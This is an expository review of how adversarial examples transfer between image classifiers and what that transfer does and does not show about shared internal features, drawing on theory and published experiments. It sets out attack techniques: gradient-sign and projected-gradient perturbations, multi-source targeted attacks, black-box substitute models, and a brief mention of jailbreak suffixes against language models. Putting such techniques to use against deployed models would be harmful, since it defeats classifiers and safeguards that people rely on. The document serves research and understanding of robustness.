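# Transfer of adversarial examples and jailbreaks between models as evidence of shared features

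## What transfer is and what it could show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. In the standard case, an image classifier, which is a neural network trained to name the object in a picture, labels a photograph correctly until someone adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to the pixels. The classifier then outputs a wrong label, such as "ostrich", although the photograph looks the same to a person.

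Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They reported that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different pictures. This is called transfer, and it surprised them. Two training runs start from different random weights and end at different ones, so one would expect the exact perturbation that fools a network to be specific to its training run. If the perturbation also fools other networks, the networks must have something in common. Researchers often call this "similar features", a phrase that covers several claims of very different strength.

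### Finding a perturbation

The definition of an adversarial example needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, since otherwise replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore first defines a set of allowed perturbations around each image. The usual choice is to let each pixel value change by at most a small amount ε (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation).

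In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justify this rule by noting that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argue that a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences too small to record. Transfer experiments usually allow larger changes. In their review of the field, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 16/255, about 6% of the range, and describe this as common practice. Others measure the average change over all pixels instead. A looser limit lets the attacker change the image more, so transfer figures obtained under different limits are not comparable.

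To find a perturbation, the attacker runs the machinery of training in reverse. Training computes a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the model's answer to image x differs from the true label y, and adjusts the weights to bring it down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for every pixel value the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

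x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error more. Projected gradient descent, the stronger method that Mądry and colleagues favour, takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within ε of the original if it has moved too far.

These tiny changes matter because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn. The limit ε is small, but n is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

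### Counting transfers

These methods follow a model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to its weights. The source model is the one on which the attacker builds the attack. The target model is the one on which the attacker then tries the finished input, with no further adjustment. (Wang and colleagues use the words "surrogate" and "victim".)

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Targeted transfer is the more demanding test because two models can both misclassify a damaged image for unrelated reasons, but they are less likely to assign it the same wrong label out of a thousand by chance.

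The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also succeed on the target. Suppose both models correctly classify 800 of 1,000 images. An untargeted attack fools the source on 600 of the 800, and 240 of those 600 altered images also fool the target. The transfer rate is 240/600, or 40%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it the same way, as the probability that an attack fools the target given that it fooled the source and that both models classified the original correctly.

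Papers use different denominators. Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example, whether or not it worked on the source. If 20 of the 200 failed attacks also fool the target, their formula gives 260/800, or 32.5%. Dividing by all 1,000 images gives 24%, but that figure drops whenever either model is less accurate or the attack is weaker, which has nothing to do with transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) partly avoids this problem by testing only images that all its models classify correctly. For targeted attacks, it reports a "matching rate", the share of altered images to which the target model assigns the chosen label.

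Transfer rates also need a baseline, because random noise causes some misclassifications too. If noise of the same size fooled the target on 15% of the images, a good part of the 40% would have nothing to do with the source model. Szegedy and colleagues ran random noise through the same networks for this comparison.

### The universality hypothesis

Interest in transfer as scientific evidence, and not only as a security problem, owes much to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out three claims for the field and called them deliberately speculative.

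Their first claim concerns features. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. They define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, or sometimes a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. Their examples include a family of curve detectors, each of which responds to curved edges at a given angle. The second claim concerns circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. A network builds its curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer, and a researcher can see this in the weights.

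The third claim is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists it among the core hypotheses. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a catalogue of visual features, which Olah and colleagues compare to a periodic table. If it is mostly false, researchers have to start again with every new model.

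Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for universality as anecdotal. Comparing networks feature by feature is slow, and testing for transfer seems faster. It requires only the target's outputs, and it is an intervention, since someone changes the input and the output changes. The rough argument is that the attacker tuned the perturbation to one network's weights, through all of its layers, so it should have little effect on a second network if the first network's detectors were unique to it. Since the perturbation does affect the second network, the argument goes, that network has similar detectors.

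The last step is the weak point, because the experimenter perturbs the input and observes only the output, and many different internal computations could connect the two. This is often overlooked in the literature. For example, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects the proposed explanations of transfer and groups similar features, similar weights and similar decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where a model's answer changes) under the heading of models learning similar knowledge. These are different claims that need different evidence.

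### Four meanings of "shared features"

From weakest to strongest, someone who says that two models share features may mean that:

1. the models exploit the same patterns in the data;
2. they compute nearly the same function on inputs close to the data;
3. their internal geometry matches, up to rotation;
4. they contain the same internal features and circuits.

The claims are ordered by how ambitious they are, but a more ambitious claim need not imply a less ambitious one. For instance, two networks could have matching activations at a middle layer and still compute different answers from them.

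Two models could share features in the sense that they use the same patterns in the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, such as one that measures how furry an image is. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some positive ρ. This definition doesn't involve a network, so an input feature in this sense is a property of the dataset, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by the likelihood that any two models learn similar non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

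Suppose a researcher scrambles the fur in a set of test photographs and two classifiers both lose accuracy. Both were evidently using fur, but they may still compute different functions. If one relies heavily on fur and slightly on ear shape, and the other does the opposite, they will disagree about many animals.

Transfer could show that two models compute similar functions. One way to test this is to start from an image, move in a fixed direction until each model changes its answer, and compare the two distances. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) defines such a measure, the inter-boundary distance. If the two distances are close in many directions, the models behave alike near the data, and an attack that pushes an image well past one model's boundary will probably push it past the other's. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer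 to different models learning similar functions when trained for the same task.

Even exact agreement between two networks' outputs does not show that they have the same internal geometry. Let h be the activations in a network's last hidden layer and W the weights that turn them into scores, so that the output is Wh. Now take a second network whose activations are Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and whose output weights are WA⁻¹. Its scores are WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, identical on every input. A rotation would preserve the distances and angles between activations, but a matrix that stretches some directions and squeezes others would change them.

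To test whether two networks share the same geometry, a researcher has to record the activations inside both on the same images and look for a rotation that aligns the two sets of points. Allowing for rotation is reasonable because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and because Szegedy and colleagues found random directions in a layer as easy to interpret as single neurons, which led them to suggest that the space as a whole carries the information. A good match shows that images close together in one layer are also close together in the other.

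Similar activations in two layers do not show what either layer has detected. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a sophisticated dog-body detector, which would correlate strongly because they respond to much the same photographs, yet are importantly different features. The same caution applies to studies that match single neurons, such as *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which defines a universal neuron by highly correlated activations across five language models trained from scratch, though it also examines what the neurons do causally. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) would tie features more closely to geometry by defining two networks as having the same features if some rotation makes their feature directions coincide. Applying this definition still requires identifying the feature directions in each network first, and a match between the networks'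 overall activations does not identify them.

Universality proper is the claim that different models form the same features and circuits. To prove it, Olah and colleagues would want researchers to characterise several features carefully, show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same weight structure connects them in each. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* is one attempt at this. It takes two vision models that both correctly label an image "rabbit" and examines how much of the computation leading to that label they share. The method extracts features jointly across the layers of both models, then checks whether the shared ones are enough to preserve each model's classifications.

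Agreement in behaviour is a poor substitute for this work. Networks can learn modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n), a task whose correct function is known exactly. Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that networks trained on identical data for this task had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this. If specialists can disagree about whether two tiny networks share a circuit even when they know what the networks compute, matching errors on photographs will not settle whether two image models share features.

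Transfer experiments measure models' outputs. A high transfer rate is direct evidence that two models respond alike to certain small changes, which supports part of the same-function claim, but only for the directions the attack uses. It supports the same-patterns claim only if the perturbation corresponds to something predictive in the data, since a weakness of a shared architecture could also cause transfer. Treating transfer as evidence of shared geometry or circuits requires a further assumption, that networks that fail alike also work alike inside.

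### Lineage

All of this assumes that the source and target models are unrelated, and often they are not. Lineage is the descent of one model from another, through shared weights or through training on the other's outputs. A model can inherit internal features this way, so transfer between models related by lineage is not evidence that separate training runs converge on the same features.

Shared weights are the simpler case. Developers of image classifiers often start from a large pretrained network, called a backbone, and adapt it to their own task, so two classifiers built on the same backbone begin with identical internals. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests how well attacks transfer when the attacker knows more or less about how the target was made.

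A model can also descend from another through its outputs, which is easier to miss. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes an attacker who sends inputs to the target, collects the labels it returns, trains a substitute model on them and builds the attack on the substitute. The method is sensible as an attack, but its success is almost no evidence of convergence, because the substitute learned its task by imitating the target. Language models have the same problem, since developers adapt one another's released weights and train on text that other models generated. This complicates the interpretation of experiments with jailbreak suffixes, the machine-optimized strings that make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

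Shared lineage can also mislead studies that examine circuits directly. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how language models from several families decide which of two numbers is larger. It reports a consistent circuit within the Qwen family but qualitatively different circuits in other families. A study of Qwen models alone might have wrongly concluded that the circuit was universal.

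Shared ancestry may not explain all transfer, and experiments can test this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines systems that share most of their parts but differ in one, such as the purifier, which cleans an image before the rest of the system processes it. If the shared parts alone caused transfer, the rate would stay high whichever purifier the experimenter used, so a rate that changes with the purifier suggests that the purifier contributes. The equivalent test for whole models is to compare transfer between related models with transfer between unrelated ones. Transfer should fall sharply outside the family if it comes from inheritance, but much of it should remain if it comes from convergence.

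The cleanest way to rule out lineage is to train both models from scratch, from different random weights and on data that do not overlap. Szegedy and colleagues did this by splitting the MNIST training images of handwritten digits into two separate sets of 30,000. But both sets come from the same collection and share its regularities, which any well-trained model will pick up however it represents them. Those regularities alone could explain transfer between the two networks.

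## Theory: when an attack must transfer and when it need not

For simple models, one can work out exactly what two classifiers must have in common for an attack on one to work on the other. This requirement is much weaker than having the same internal features.

### Linear models

A linear classifier gives an image x the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. Suppose the score is positive and the answer is correct. The attacker may move the image a distance of up to ε, measured here as straight-line distance in pixel space (the square root of the summed squared changes) rather than as a limit on each pixel. The most damaging change, δ = −ε·w/‖w‖, moves the image directly against the weights and lowers the score by ε‖w‖.

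If the attacker now shows the same altered image to a second linear classifier with weights v, its score falls by

ε · (v·w)/‖w‖ = ε‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. An attack built on the second classifier itself would have lowered the score by ε‖v‖, so cos θ is the fraction of the damage that carries over. At 60 degrees half of it does, at 90 degrees none, and beyond 90 degrees the attack makes the second classifier more confident in the right answer. The label changes if ε cos θ exceeds the distance from the image to the second classifier's boundary.

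Two weight vectors with random directions in 150,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,000, or 0.0026, so a perturbation made for one model would need to be nearly 400 times as large as a direct attack to fool the other. Transfer between linear models therefore shows that their weights are related, but the relation can be weak. At a cosine of 0.2, a perturbation five times as large as a direct attack is enough, and training on similar data could easily produce a cosine that high.

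Goodfellow and colleagues extended this reasoning to neural networks. They proposed that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. Similar data lead to similar linear weights, and so to similar adversarial examples. This would also explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To test this, they built adversarial examples on a deep network and tried them on two shallow ones. They found that many of the shared mistakes fitted the linear account, but acknowledged that not all did.

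Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation of adversarial examples as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested its main assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear: they divide the input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function within each. The paper found that the line between an image and its adversarial version crossed many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction did. If the linear explanation held strictly, both images would lie in the same region, so the paper concludes that the assumption is false.

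That objection holds against strict linearity, but it is weaker against the account of transfer, because the number of regions does not measure how much the slope changes from one to the next. An attack can still transfer if both models slope the same way on average along its path.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replaced the weights with gradients, which lets the same formula apply to curved models. Near an image x, a small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by about δ·∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image. The attacker follows the source's gradient ∇ℓ̂ instead, so δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖, and the target's loss rises by

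Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos(∇ℓ̂, ∇ℓ).

The cosine, called gradient alignment, is the only term that compares the two models. The gradient size ‖∇ℓ‖ depends only on the target and measures how easily any attack can affect it.

Demontis and colleagues add that transfer also depends on something the formula leaves out, how much retraining the source on a fresh sample of the same data would change its loss. A complex model, one with a large capacity to fit its training set, has a bumpy loss surface, and the attacker may end up on a bump that exists only because of the particular training sample. Such an attack can fail even on the same classifier trained on other data.

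Complexity therefore tends to make a model easier to fool, because its gradients are larger, but attacks built on a complex model tend to transfer poorly. Attacks can transfer far more often from a simple model to a complex one than the other way, although the alignment is the same in both directions. This asymmetry is a problem for using transfer rates to measure similarity, which should not depend on which model is the source.

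To test this, the team trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and a separate 5,900 for the source, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model, from linear classifiers to small neural networks. The simpler versions were better sources on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment correlated with how much of a direct attack's effect the transferred attack achieved. The main findings held on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps.

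Transfer can require little similarity between models. The attacks in these experiments also fooled random forests, which have no gradient and nothing resembling a network's internal features. A random forest classifies by a vote of many decision trees, each of which compares one pixel after another with a threshold. In one tree, a node tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output. The attack worked because it changed nearly every pixel slightly, and some of those pixels had values close to a threshold. Random noise could cross such a threshold too, which is a good reason to insist on a noise baseline. On the malware task, where the attacker could change only a few inputs, the forests were much more robust.

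Gradient alignment is also an incomplete guide to transfer, because a gradient describes the slope at only one point. *TRS* (2021) proves that gradients at right angles do not by themselves guarantee low transfer. For example, two decision boundaries could be shaped like fine staircases that climb the same diagonal, with one flat wherever the other is vertical. Their slopes are perpendicular everywhere, but they are never more than a step apart, so any perturbation that goes well past one boundary also passes the other.

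Transfer also depends on smoothness, a limit β on how fast the gradient can change from one input to the next (β = 0 for a linear model). *TRS* derives a lower and an upper bound on transfer from gradient alignment and smoothness. The lower bound has roughly the form C − k√(1 − s), where s is the lowest gradient alignment over all inputs and C and k are positive constants. As the models get smoother, the two bounds move closer together and alignment predicts transfer better. Because s is a worst case, the lower bound may guarantee nothing for a real network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a similar lower bound with a tighter measure of smoothness, taken on the data.

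*TRS* also trained groups of models that classify together. Under a projected gradient descent attack on small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), the group's accuracy was 0% when training penalised only aligned gradients and 50.5% when it also enforced smoothness. The difference fits the theory but doesn't isolate transfer, because the attacker had full access to the group and the smoothness penalty shrinks gradients, which makes each model harder to fool on its own.

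### How many directions transfer

A gradient gives one attack direction per image. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how many independent directions would fool a model, since two models with large sets of adversarial directions are more likely to share some.

Their method relies on simple geometry. Suppose a perturbation raises the loss enough if it has at least a fraction α of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient, which means its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines between any one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can meet the threshold. The paper shows how to construct that many if the input has enough dimensions. For example, if a fifth of the full effect is enough, there are 25 such directions.

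They applied this to two fully connected networks (in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer) trained on MNIST digits, and allowed perturbations of length 5. On average, they found 44.28 perpendicular adversarial directions per image on the source network, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. The directions enclose a continuous region of adversarial inputs. When they drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space these directions span, 99% fooled the source and 89% fooled the target.

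The abstract reports this as a space of about 25 dimensions, but the number depends on the perturbation budget and the architecture. Under the linear approximation, doubling the allowed length halves α and so quadruples the count. The budget was also large, since a length of 5 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each one by about 18% of its range, almost three times the 16/255 common in transfer experiments on photographs. For two convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the team found 15.18 directions on the source and only 2.24 that transferred, although random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time.

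### How close the boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues then measured inter-boundary distances, the gaps between the points where two models change their answers along the same direction. They compared two classical classifiers, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, with each other and with a neural network. From each test image they moved in three directions: towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, and a random input that the model puts in another class.

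In all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image for most pairs of models. For example, on the path from an image towards the nearest image of another class, the logistic regression changed its answer after a distance of about 4, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 away from that point. But the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger when the support vector machine was the source. The researchers attributed this to the way their implementation handles more than two classes.

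For two neural networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap between it and the target's boundary was 0.32. Adversarial training, a defence that trains the target on adversarial examples, moved the target's boundary only slightly, widening the gap to 0.63. The target's boundary was then 2.27 away, still well within the budget of 5, so an attack that overshoots the source's boundary also reaches the target's.

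These measurements are better evidence than a transfer rate that two models compute similar functions, because they include directions that were not chosen to cause errors. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that transfer reveals shared internal features. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the pixels into probabilities, with no hidden layers and so no internal features for a neural network to share, yet its decision boundaries lie close to the network's.

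### When the data guarantee transfer

The two models do share the data, and Tramèr and colleagues found conditions under which this is enough for an attack to transfer. Their attack uses no source model. It computes the average image of each of two classes, then moves every image a fixed distance along the difference between the averages, towards the wrong class.

To prove that this fools a classifier, they write the classifier as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the image into a list of features and w weights them. For a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. Their theorem needs two conditions:

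- The weights w must point, at least partly, along the difference between the two classes' average features. The cosine between them must be much larger than the classifier's error rate.
- The map φ must roughly preserve the direction of the attack, so that a shift between the average images becomes a shift between the average features, without too much movement sideways.

If both conditions hold, the attack fools the classifier with non-zero probability. This is a weak guarantee, so the researchers also tried the attack on handwritten 3s and 7s, with a shift of length 4.

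| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images | φ preserves the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | no |

All four models satisfied the first condition, and every linear or quadratic model that violated it had low accuracy. So for this task, any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model must share these adversarial examples. Transfer follows from the class averages and both models' accuracy. The theorem does not cover the convolutional network, which was the most robust but still misclassified 24% of the shifted images.

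The attack also worked on Android malware data. Changing fewer than 10 of the 1,000 yes-or-no features per app reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### Two vulnerable models that share no attack

Two accurate models that are both vulnerable to adversarial examples need not share them. Tramèr and colleagues stated the hypothesis that any two such models would, then built a counterexample.

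They again used 3s and 7s, a linear model and a quadratic model. On the original images, both models were over 98% accurate, and gradient attacks transferred between them at a rate above 60%. They then altered the dataset by letting pixels take negative values and planting a signal in two pixels at the centre. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern. Either pixel alone is uninformative because it can be positive or negative in both classes, but the sign of their product identifies the digit perfectly.

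A linear model can only add up weighted pixels, so it cannot use the signal and still relies on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply pairs of pixels, and it relies on the product. Both models trained on the altered data were still easy to fool, the linear one with ordinary gradient attacks and the quadratic one by changing signs in the centre pixels. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, so the attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

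So an attack need not transfer between two accurate but fragile models, even if they were trained on identical images. For attacks to transfer, the models also have to rely on the same patterns, which is the weakest meaning of "shared features". But the example is artificial, and one of its models could not have represented the planted signal. It does not show that two networks of the same design would differ in this way on natural data, and the researchers left open whether this happens on any real dataset.

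### The same function with rotated activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which two models agree completely, to distinguish attacks on the input from representation-space attacks, which perturb a network's internal activations directly.

Suppose one network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H activations and w is the readout, the weights that turn them into a score. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and readout Qᵀw gives the same score on every input, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. This includes every altered input x + δ, so every input attack has the same effect on both networks. Adding the same perturbation d to both networks' activations instead changes the first network's score by w·d and the second's by (Qᵀw)·d = w·Qd. These changes are equal for every d only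 if Q leaves the readout unchanged (wᵀQ = wᵀ).

An example with two activations is enough to show the difference. The second network rotates every pair of activations (a, b) by 90 degrees to (−b, a), and a positive score means "cat".

| | First network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Readout | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Score | 3 | 3 |
| Score after adding (−4, 0) to the activations | −1 | 3 |
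| Score after an input change that moves the first network's activations to (−1, 2) | −1 | −1 |

The activation attack flips the first network's answer but has no effect on the second's, because it changes the activations along an axis that the second network's readout does not use. The input attack flips both answers, because it passes through each network's own φ and so reaches the second network's readout already rotated. With a rotation of 180 degrees, the activation attack would backfire and raise the second network's score from 3 to 7.

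In general, the fraction of the best activation attack's effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and the cosine behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1/H, because the squares of H interchangeable coordinates must add up to 1. The attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. For large H the cosine is close to normally distributed, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected size of the carried-over effect is about

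√(2/(πH)).

In two dimensions the exact average is 2/π, or 64%. For H = 4,096, a common width for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues also bound the chance of a larger effect. At this width, the chance that 10% or more carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

They concede that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, and they test the prediction separately in image and language models. Networks may also differ by less, since training might favour certain orientations, and a layer that sets all negative activations to zero could not produce the (−2, 3) in the table. The 1.2% figure assumes that nothing aligns the two networks. The result for input attacks doesn't need this assumption, because it holds for any invertible Q.

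### What a shared function leaves open

The rotated network has different coordinates from the original, but arguably the same features. Every direction in one has an exact counterpart in the other, so the two networks share all their features if features that coincide after a rotation count as the same. Perfect transfer is therefore compatible with different internal geometry, but it takes another example to show that it is compatible with different features.

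Suppose one network's last hidden layer has two neurons, one measuring fur and one measuring ear shape, and the readout adds them. A second network's last hidden layer has a single neuron that computes the same sum directly from the pixels. The two networks give the same score to every image, so every input attack transfers perfectly in both directions, and no experiment that changes inputs and records outputs could distinguish the networks. But only the first has a fur detector, and no rotation could match the two layers because they have different numbers of dimensions.

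Transfer is therefore a property of the functions that models compute. A failed transfer proves that two functions differ somewhere near the image, but even perfect transfer does not determine what the hidden layers contain. These theorems do not imply that networks fooled by the same perturbations also work similarly inside. That might be true if the way a network packs its features together, as in superposition (storing more features than it has dimensions), also determines which perturbations fool it. Only experiments on trained networks can test whether it does.

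## Measured transfer between image classifiers

The first transfer experiments on trained networks used small images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on one half of the MNIST training images and a third on the other half. The first and third had the same layout, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, while the second had layers of 123 and 456. For every test image, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool a given network. The average size was about 0.06, measured as the root mean square of the pixel changes on a scale from 0 to 1. They then enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1. The attacks built on the first network produced these error rates:

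| Target | Size 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 | Random noise of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same half of the data, different layout | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Other half of the data, same layout | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The noise had almost no effect, since all three networks already misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The smallest perturbations caused only slightly more errors than the noise in the network trained on the other half. The evidence for transfer across separate data comes mainly from the enlarged perturbations, which caused error rates between 22% and 50%. The same enlarged perturbations caused error rates of at least 96% when transferred between the two networks trained on the same half. Transfer therefore did not require shared training images, but it was much more frequent with them.

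Papernot and colleagues compared models that differ much more: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They first trained five models with each method, on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of attacks transferred between logistic regressions and at least 49% between neural networks, while the other three methods were more resistant.

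The researchers then tested whether attacks transferred between different machine learning methods. Attacks built on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. The neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38% of the adversarial examples, depending on the source model. The fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by a quarter of its range, four times the usual limit for photographs. The researchers could not adjust their attack on decision trees to match the size of the others, so its perturbations averaged about 1%, against 11.5% for the other attacks. The high rates for the decision tree could largely reflect the same sensitivity to pixel thresholds that made random forests easy to fool.

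### Shared failures and shared answers

Liu and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to test five convolutional networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets of different depths. They selected 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and allowed perturbations with a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 9% of the range. The table shows how often each network gave a wrong answer (first two columns) or the attacker's chosen answer (last two).

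| Target | Noise of equal size | Untargeted, one source | Targeted, one source | Targeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 17% | 61–81% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 14% | 62–87% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 66–83% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 26% | 79–81% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 33% | 82–95% | 1% | 11% |

Untargeted attacks did far better than noise on every network. Targeted attacks almost always produced the chosen label on the network used to create them, but rarely on any other. Later work found the same gap, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) still describes targeted transfer as much harder.

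The same wrong label from two networks is stronger evidence of shared features than a failure by both to give the right label. If a perturbation hides a zebra's stripes, both networks might stop outputting "zebra" simply because the evidence for it is gone. In this experiment, however, the attacker's target for a zebra photograph was "apiary". For two networks to classify the zebra as an apiary, the perturbation must add some pattern that both associate with apiaries. Noise never produced the target label on any of the five networks.

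Liu and colleagues also mapped the networks' labels across a flat slice through the space of images, centred on a photograph of an anemone fish. The boundaries of the region labelled "anemone fish" lined up well across the networks, but far outside that region the networks disagreed on the label. At most 21 of the 1,000 labels appeared anywhere in the slice.

Attacking four networks at once made targeted transfer far more common, with rates of 11% to 46% on the fifth. These perturbations were larger, at about 30, but single-source attacks of that size still reached only 0–5%. The networks evidently shared some patterns for the target classes, but an attack on one network rarely found them, probably because each network can also be fooled in ways that work on no other. The ResNets had an advantage as targets because two of the four sources were also ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had the lowest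 rates, and none of their sources had a similar architecture.

The team then submitted targeted adversarial examples to Clarifai, a commercial classifier with unknown training data and a different set of labels. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images built on VGG-16, and labels close to the attacker's target for 2%. For images built on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye whether a label was close to the target.

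The gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular, yet attacks transferred between them, which seems to contradict the theory of aligned gradients. Perturbation size may explain much of this. The perturbations had size 23, some 15 to 19 times the roughly 1.2 to 1.6 needed to fool the source network. If the linear approximation held, a cosine of about 0.06 between the gradients would be enough for transfer at that size, and such a value is easy to mistake for zero. The attack also took 100 steps, so its final direction could differ considerably from the gradient at the original image.

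### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Untargeted attacks can also lead different networks to the same wrong label. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted attacks on VGG-16, the two networks in a pair gave the same wrong label for 13% to 40% of the images that fooled both. Random guessing among the 999 wrong labels would produce a match 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because networks tend to confuse similar categories. Two networks that fail to recognise one breed of dog may both name the breed that looks most like it.

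Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied this agreement directly. They call it a same mistake if the target gives the source's wrong answer and a different mistake if it gives another wrong answer. In one test, they attacked a ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a target class chosen at random for each, so the usual confusions between similar classes should matter little. The perturbations changed each pixel value by about 2% of its range on average. They fooled the ResNet-18 on 4,586 images, which the team then showed to a VGG-16:

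- The VGG-16 classified 3,910 correctly.
- It made the same mistake on 426.
- It made a different mistake on 250.

Only 15% of the attacks transferred, but 63% of those caused the same mistake in both networks. If the VGG-16's errors had been spread randomly over the nine wrong classes, about 11% would have matched. There can therefore be good evidence that two networks respond to the same pattern even when few attacks transfer between them.

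Across three datasets, pairs of models with higher transfer rates also made the same mistakes more often, with correlations above 0.99. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because shared mistakes made up most of the failures. Even when two networks had the same architecture and initial weights, about 20% of targeted one-step attacks on one dataset caused them to make different mistakes. Larger perturbations produced more shared mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

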